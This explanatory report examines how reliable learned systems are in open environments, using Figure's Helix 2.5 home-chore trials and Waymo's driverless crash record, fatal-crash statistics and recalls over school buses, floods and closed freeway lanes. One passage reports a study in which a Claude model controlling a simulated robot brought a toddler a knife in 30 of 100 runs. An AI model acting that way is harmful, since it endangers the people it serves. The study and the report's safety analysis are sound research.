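In September 2026, Adcock (2026), chief executive of the robot maker Figure, announced the largest test in unfamiliar homes, for which the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its human-shaped robots, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. The most detailed figures are in a Korean forum post, 박 (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and training on the three chores but had not first been trained on Index, the company's collection of recorded human behaviour.

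| Chore | Completed without Index | Completed with Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure had collected no data in these homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training for the chores. It used one fixed version of the model for each chore. As with π0.5, the test was whether skills the robots had learned elsewhere would work in new homes.

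The scoring was much stricter than π0.5's. A trial failed if the robot left even one toy on the floor or if a person had to step in for safety. If a robot handles each of 14 toys successfully 94% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it clears all 14 only 42% of the time (0.94¹⁴). The 40% success rate for toys is therefore compatible with fairly reliable handling of single objects, and it is not directly comparable with π0.5's partial-credit scores.

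The improvement from 8% to 56% shows that training on human behaviour can carry over to robots. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that each 1,000 hours of the collection contains 116 different environments, 373 tasks and 1,146 objects. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"*, a Chinese report on the test, none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the collection. Index added both more data and more varied data, so this experiment, unlike the π0.5 study, cannot separate the effects of quantity and variety. Figure also trained four models on growing portions of Index and found that the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling of the data, but the number of completed chores need not improve at the same rate.

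智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which a robot missed a toy, changed its angle and tried again. In the same video, a person handed the robot its basket. Folding four towels took more than five minutes. The folding was nearly faultless, but most people would be much faster.

### Help from a distance

Companies already sell housework done by robots that people partly control. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the start-up Tau Robotics charges selected customers $30 an hour and usually sends two robots. A person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI. The service shows that the robots can physically do the work, but it provides little evidence of how well a learned system would do it alone.

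Another company, 1X, plans to use people more selectively. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that owners of its $20,000 NEO robot will be able to schedule supervision by a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Scheduling requires someone to know in advance which tasks will need supervision. The supervision also means that a stranger may see into the home through the robot's cameras.

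Black and colleagues had a human expert choose π0.5's subtasks, expecting this to show the upper limit of its performance, but the model did slightly better when it chose its own. This suggests that advice about what to do next would have added little on these chores. A robot that cannot grasp a drawer handle instead needs someone to control its arms remotely, which requires a good connection and the operator's full attention.

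### From one chore to months of work

A robot that did ten chores a day at Helix 2.5's success rate of 56% would fail at more than four of them. To fail only once a month, it would need to succeed 99.7% of the time, and to fail only once a year, 99.97%. If the robot noticed every failure and had the same independent chance on a second attempt, its success rate would rise to 81%. But a robot that fails to open a handle once may well fail again for the same reason, and some failures, such as breaking a glass, can't be fixed by retrying.

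Showing such reliability would also take far more testing. A robot that fails once in 300 chores on average still has about a 5% chance of completing 900 in a row, so an engineer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 300 needs about 900 chores without a failure. Showing that a robot fails less than once a year would take about 11,000. Given Figure's time limits, the 420 trials with Helix 2.5 took at most about 72 hours of robot time. Over months in one home, the furniture moves, the robot's joints wear, and situations too rare to appear in those 72 hours start to occur.

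Robots have worked for longer in more bounded settings. Salvador reports that an earlier Figure robot spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in 2025, where it positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. BMW added safety barriers and partitions, which a family with small children cannot easily install. In *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026), a Chinese report on home robots, the researcher Liu Shaoshan says the main challenge is to keep working safely and reliably in a changing home, rather than to perform any single action. Another developer quoted in the report wants to start with hotels and apartment buildings, which supply frequent, varied work and data for further training. Longer household trials have also begun, and *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that a first batch of 100 SeeLight S1 robots has entered household testing.

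A completion rate also treats different kinds of failure alike. In Figure's test, a towel left beside the basket and a trial that someone stopped for safety each counted as one failure, but nobody would be there to stop an unattended robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. Still, the models' safe behaviour in text did not reliably carry over to controlling a robot, where they had to recognise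 the toddler and the knife themselves.

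## The crash record of driverless taxis

Figure tested its household robots for at most about 72 hours. Waymo, a taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 22,000 years to match that. Waymo's cars drove those miles on public streets in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This record is the strongest evidence so far that a largely learned system can work in an open environment, though it is much more informative about injuries than about deaths.

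### How a Waymo car deals with surprises

A Waymo car carries three kinds of sensor that fail in different conditions. Cameras detect signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar uses laser light to measure distance and map the shape of the surroundings. Radar measures speed and works through heavy rain and dust. If fog hides a pedestrian from the cameras, another sensor may still detect that something is there.

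The car also has a detailed map, which the company prepares before opening a service. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a kind of memory that lets the onboard computer use more of its processing for what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The map makes part of an open environment familiar in advance. It helps least where the street has just changed, so the software treats it as one input among several and the company keeps updating it.

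A few large neural networks turn all this into driving decisions. They have to recognise other people and predict what they will do, since a cyclist who looks over one shoulder may be about to change lanes. Waymo used to have many small modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. It now prefers fewer, larger models that learn from data which details matter, rather than relying on engineers' assumptions. Some are vision-language models, like the ones that household robots start from, and they help with scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

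In Waymo's cars, a separate layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law and can block it, so no single network controls the car from pixels to steering. That layer is partly learned too, but the limits are not. Waymo's crash record therefore reflects both a learned system and a good deal of conventional engineering around it, and nobody outside the company knows how the learned part would perform without that engineering.

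Simulation supplies the rare events. In Waymo's simulator, other drivers react to the simulated car, so if it brakes hard, the car behind has to brake too. The system can therefore learn from the consequences of its own actions, which it cannot do from recordings alone because recorded traffic does not respond to it. This helps only as far as the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Another learned program, the Critic, searches real and simulated trips for poor driving.

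In uncertain situations, a Waymo car can request information from a remote human while it continues to drive itself. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and none of the five areas in its crash analysis gets much snow.

Remote advice cannot help in an emergency that lasts a second. In January 2026 a child ran into the road in front of a Waymo in Santa Monica. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports the company's account that the car slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had lost about seven-eighths of its energy before the impact.

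### Compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

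At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo had about 182.

The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs. If a taxi fleet drives 80% of its miles in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, the right benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 injury crashes per million miles, even if most human driving takes place in the suburbs.

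Waymo also corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which federal researchers estimate are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries don't include this correction.

If crashes are independent, chance could have moved the 82% figure for injuries of all kinds by only about three percentage points either way. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. Even if chance made that count unusually low, the true rate would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

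The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes (88 compared with 169), though a driver has limited control over being hit from behind.

Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, first with 7.1 million miles of data and later with 56.7 million. A more independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, which include scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of 736 crashes.

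This left 64 crashes for Waymo cars without a driver in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result in any city. Teoh and colleagues' injury rates for the city imply 76% fewer, and their reduction for crashes of all kinds is only 35%, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent judgements about what people report. The analyses differ mainly in their benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense central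 streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area.

Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 includes very minor injuries, while Teoh and colleagues' overall human rate of 1.49 includes only crashes known to the police. Even in this comparison, which is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, its rate is 55% lower. The exact percentage depends heavily on the benchmark, but no reasonable benchmark seems to reverse the result.

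### What the critics say

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several researchers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, points out that Waymo has driven mostly on urban streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both analyses exclude freeways from the human figures, which addresses most of this objection, but not all of it. In Teoh and colleagues' data, about 37% of the human crashes happened on roads with limits of 45 miles per hour or more, compared with 6% of Waymo's. Neither analysis adjusts for the time of day, which may bias the comparison against Waymo, since a larger share of its crashes happened in the dark.

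Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. About half of Waymo's miles in California are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across all driverless operators. In the crashes compared, someone was hurt in 66% of those with human drivers, 28% of the driverless ones, and 44% of the driverless ones with passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between human-driven and driverless crashes. This gap is in how often a crash hurts someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that crashes with airbag deployment, which do not depend on passengers, fell by the same 82%. The reply is convincing for crashes as a whole, but less so for the exact injury figure.

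The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a sober, attentive person. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which makes their crash rate very hard to calculate. The closest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent car models. This comparison controls for the car, but the human drivers still include drunk ones.

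Liu also objects that Waymo controls its own data. The company replies that anyone can download its mileage and crash list, and federal rules require it to report crashes, but it also writes the accounts of those crashes. Jang had a language model read these accounts and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of account to find that Waymo cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers do. Their finding rests on only two crashes and may be too favourable to Waymo because of how the accounts are written.

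Jang avoided the problem by using the recorded point of contact. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind somewhat less often per mile than human drivers. They saw no sign that abrupt braking had made the ratio look better by causing more of these crashes.

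Waymo's figures leave out crashes that its cars cause without being touched, because police data do not list untouched human-driven cars either. Boing Boing (2025) quotes an Arizona news investigation that found at least one such case, in which a confused Waymo caused other vehicles to crash. The exclusion is consistent, but it means the comparison cannot detect whether driverless cars confuse other drivers more than human drivers do.

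Missy Cummings, who argues that machines perform worse as uncertainty grows, wants companies to disclose how much "human babysitting" their cars receive. Waymo points to an outside audit, which found that its remote assistance meets industry standards. An audit of procedures does not measure how often advice prevented a crash, so the crash record reflects the combined performance of the cars and their remote assistants.

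Koopman adds that each major software update could make the cars worse, and that companies should "reset the odometer" afterwards. Each version would then have too few crashes to judge its safety. The average reduction in injury crashes has changed little so far, from 80% in the analysis at 7.1 million miles to 82% in the latest, but this doesn't guarantee that the next update will be as safe.

Driverless taxis could increase the total number of injury crashes, even with a lower crash rate per mile, if they added enough traffic. At an 82% lower rate, they would have to drive more than about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. A taxi that ran empty for half its miles would drive two miles for each one it replaced, which is well below that threshold.

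### Other companies

These results do not apply to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early operations in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise crashed considerably more often. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise car. The car then dragged the person about 20 feet as it pulled over. General Motors closed Cruise the following year.

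Tesla designed its robotaxis to drive with cameras and no lidar. Waymo's 200 million miles come from cars with cameras, lidar and radar, and show that this combination works. Waymo also considers them proof that cameras are not enough, but they do not show that a camera-only car would fail. In January 2026 an IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that there was too little data on Tesla's or Zoox's driverless services to draw any conclusions. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that companies other than Waymo do not provide their driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

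Jang's ratio can be calculated without knowing how far the cars drove. Excluding Waymo, driverless cars still hit the vehicle in front about once for every seven times they were hit, but there are so few such crashes that the true figure could be anything from zero to almost one in two.

### Counting rare deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of driving m miles without any is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm is about 3. As with the household robot's 900 chores without a failure, 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers therefore requires it to drive this far without a death:

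m = 3 ÷ r = 3 ÷ (1.1 per 100 million miles) ≈ 273 million miles

Waymo has driven almost exactly this distance, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, one was in a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco that NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, in Tempe, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of a slowing Waymo, and another car then struck the rider, who died. In August 2026, after the period that Waymo's analysis covers, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, finds no proof that Waymo caused any of the three deaths.

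Each fatal crash raises the distance needed. The figure of 1.1 is also the wrong benchmark, because it counts deaths per 100 million miles driven by all vehicles, whereas Waymo's three events are fatal crashes that involved one of its cars along with other vehicles or people. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Counted by vehicle, human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

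| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.1 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

At the human benchmark rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would have been in about six by June 2026. They were in two, and the chance of two or fewer if the true average were six is about 6%. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the Dallas crash moves it further from that threshold. The benchmark is also approximate, because it covers four metropolitan areas up to 2024 and isn't matched to the streets where Waymo's cars drive.

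Waymo's cars have been in so few fatal crashes that simple averages vary widely. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided 127 million miles by two fatal crashes and got one per 64 million miles, worse than the human figure of one death per 80 million. By June 2026 the same calculation gave one per 136 million. Neither figure is reliable. Raifman also thinks Waymo has not driven far enough for clear conclusions, and the company agrees that this is true of deaths considered alone.

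The distance needed also depends on how much safer the fleet is. If its death rate were only 20% below the human rate, it would need to drive about 6 billion miles before the difference became statistically significant. Koopman estimates that clear comparisons will require around 2 billion miles.

The best evidence on deaths is still indirect. Fatal crashes mostly resemble crashes that cause serious injuries, and Waymo has had about 3 serious-injury crashes instead of the expected 58. The reduction in deaths could be smaller, however. Liu suspects that taxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a bad crash deadlier. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

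### A good average and a repeated failure

Liu estimates that about 95% of the situations in which driverless cars crash or give up are routine for people. The cars can still have a very low crash rate if each of these situations is rare, just as KataGo could beat nearly everyone and still lose repeatedly to ring attacks.

Suppose a Waymo car meets a confusing lane closure once every 100,000 miles and drives into the closed lane half the time. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars would make more than 1,300 mistakes that almost any human driver would avoid. If one in 200 of these mistakes injured someone, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would become 189, and its advantage over human drivers on injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81.5%. Mistakes that injure nobody do not change this figure. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California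 barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included three of its cars entering the same closed section without a collision.

Three cars made the same mistake in one place, as one would expect from a fleet that shares its software. Human drivers have different weaknesses, and correcting one driver does not improve the others. A flaw in Waymo's software can appear in every city on the same day, but the company can also fix it in every car with one update, if the fix works.

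## Driverless taxis at school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, into a flooded road and into closed freeway lanes. Within twelve months the company filed five recalls over these and similar failures with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall is a formal notice that describes a safety defect and its remedy. Since Waymo owns its cars and updates their software remotely, it can carry out a recall without taking any of them off the road.

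Most of these failures caused no collision, so they hardly affect Waymo's crash record. The filings are useful for learning what went wrong in the software. Driving software has to recognise what is around the car, infer what other road users are doing and why, and decide which of several demands comes first. A mistake in any of these tasks can put a car in the same wrong place, but each kind of mistake needs a different fix.

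### Cars that waited for a school bus and then drove on

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road. Other states have similar laws.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then steered around the bus's front corner, crossed in front of it near students who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

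Waymo explained the problem in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features began to cause the problem with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as holding the bus up. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

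This was a mistake about why the bus had stopped. Children were getting on or off, and the bus would have stayed there whether or not the Waymo moved. Waymo has not explained why the new predictions went wrong, but a bus waiting for children can look much like one waiting for a car to get out of its way. Knowing what the bus would do if the car moved helps to tell the two apart, and a causal model can predict that.

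The August release changed the predictions used by the features that protect buses from obstruction, but not the features themselves. For those features, the release was in effect a distribution shift caused by the car's own software. A new prediction method can be more accurate on average and still cause problems in another part of the software, so testing the method on its own might not reveal them.

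Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. This may be the Atlanta incident, although NHTSA reports that the Atlanta car stopped. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the fault. A company safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

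On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to file a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company said in a statement that it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (quoted in Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

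Local counts are higher than the 12 citations, partly because not every incident leads to a citation. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents by early January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 separate violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

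### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, this time for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the incident from video and gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

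At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on an undivided road with two lanes in each direction to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car drove past the bus before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo then passed while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

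The software correctly took the most important step, which was to stop. A remote assistant then gave the wrong answer to a simple question about what was in view. The NTSB has not yet established why, but the assistant may have had a poor view of the scene. Forty days earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistants play at stopped school buses, and how the car or the assistant decides that the car may proceed.

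The car's response to the answer matters as well. Suppose its own sensors had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and remote assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not reported the car's actual confidence level. But waiting would do little harm, while driving past a loading bus could kill a child, so a 16% chance would be a good reason to wait. Software that combined the assistant's answer with its own evidence might therefore have waited or asked again.

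Five ordinary drivers did the same thing without consulting anyone, so people are an imperfect standard on this task too. One video cannot show whether people do better or worse than Waymo's cars overall. That comparison requires knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, but the company's answer is not public. Two days later, Austin's school district recorded another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

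### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo described a general defect in which its cars might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

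Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards, such as a pothole or a patch of gravel, because hitting them at a lower speed does less damage. It helps much less with deep water, which can make a car lose control even at low speed. Stopping on a fast road risks a crash from behind, which may be why the defect appeared only on such roads, though Waymo does not give a reason.

The recall covered all 3,791 cars capable of driverless operation, along with software going back to March 2022. One software release introduced the school-bus fault. The weakness around floods is typical of the long tail of rare situations, and may have gone unnoticed for years because the cars rarely encountered deep water on fast roads.

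On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain (ODD) by changing their maps and adding weather controls to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This can work even if the software still handles floods badly, but only if somebody predicts where the water will be. In May, NHTSA wrote in its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

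### Closed lanes, a fix and more closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes on several occasions. The table combines the dates in two recalls.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and returned on 25 June |
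| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California banned it |

The cases up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs marking the entrance ramps as closed and drove past them into roadworks. The closures were planned, so in principle Waymo could have put them on its maps beforehand.

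In May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions a couple whose taxi sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it.

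The remedy, which Waymo began installing on 16 June, addressed both reasons. It improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected a possible zone, which provides some protection even if recognition is uncertain. Separately, Waymo improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. Remote assistance is still limited at freeway speeds, because a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 145 metres while it waits five seconds for an answer.

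The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last of the 3,871 affected cars received the update. By October they were driving into closed lanes again. Wilkins quotes the new recall report, 26E086, which describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes and lists eight cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo installed an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

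Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates these last three entries to 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three entries on US Route 101 to 5 November, which would place them before the update. The later date is more likely, since it matches the recall report and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which reported on 17 November that three cars had entered a closure near Burlingame the week before. If so, the update failed within three days, the first time it is known to have been tested.

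The day after those entries, according to Rivers, another Waymo tried to get past a police traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them across all lanes of a freeway. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents of 18 May. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covers Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing. It stays in force until the company shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

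Waymo then paused all freeway driving for the second time in 2026. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. On 19 November the company filed a recall of 4,488 cars over the closed-lane problem. As of 30 November it had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

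Waymo filed another recall that day, over how its cars behave at junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

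### Recognising a hazard and giving it priority

A simple model of a car's decision helps to separate these failures. Suppose there may be a hazard in the car's lane, with probability q and harm H, and the lane beside it may be closed, with probability p. If C is the harm of entering a closed lane, the car changes lanes when

p × C < q × H

Waymo's planner is certainly more complicated, and the numbers here are invented. If q is 0.3 and H is 50, the right-hand side is 15.

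If C is 100 but the software assigns only a 10% probability to the lane being closed, the left-hand side is 10 and the car enters the lane. Better recognition would fix this, because at a probability of 90% the left-hand side is 90 and the car stays where it is. If C is only 10, however, the left-hand side is 9 even at a probability of 90%, and the car still enters the closed lane. Complete certainty would raise it only to 10, so someone has to change the weights.

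One way to classify a failure is therefore to ask whether the car would have made the same mistake if its software had known exactly what was there. The Phoenix cases were failures of recognition, since Waymo reports that the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs. The flood case was mainly a failure of priority, because the car had detected the water and the possibility that it could not cross, but drove on anyway. It may also have underestimated the depth, so better recognition might have helped.

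The cars recognised the school bus but inferred the wrong reason for its stop, and then ranked getting out of its way above waiting. Correcting either error would have prevented the incidents. Waymo corrected the ranking, which is the safer repair because a car should wait for a loading school bus even if the car is in the bus's way.

The hand-signal collision may have been a failure of memory. An officer's order to stop still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer, so the software has to keep following a signal it can no longer detect, which people do without effort. Waymo's published account does not show whether the software lost track of the officer, the order or both.

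In another case, the software may have made a wrong inference about something out of view. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations into a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The crash was within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind one of the double-parked vehicles. The car could not have detected the child much earlier, but the surroundings suggested that a child might be hidden there. Whether 17 miles per hour was slow enough depends on how likely the software should have considered that possibility.

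Waymo's "and/or" for the May incidents may mean that different cars failed for different reasons, or that its engineers could not distinguish recognition failures from priority failures. The two also interact. If a system often detects road closures that aren't there, engineers have a reason to give closures less weight to avoid unnecessary braking, which also reduces the influence of real closures. The November recall mentions recognition again, but it doesn't show whether the June fix improved recognition too little or the cars met a different kind of closure.

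Unfamiliarity only partly explains these failures. School buses, traffic cones and standing water are all familiar, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. Some of the failures arose when a familiar object required an unusual response, or when two reasonable aims conflicted. More pictures of school buses would not have taught the software to wait for a bus even when the car was blocking the bus's path, but examples of the right decision or a hand-written rule might have.

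### Whether the fixes converge

Each time engineers change the software, the rate of failures changes roughly as follows:

new rate = old rate − failures removed + failures added

Suppose a fleet has 20 failures a year. A release that prevents six of them but causes one new failure a year brings the total to 15. Engineers tend to fix the most common faults first, so later releases prevent fewer failures. If each release still causes one new failure a year on average, the failure rate levels off above zero once a typical release prevents only one, unless better testing also reduces the number of new faults.

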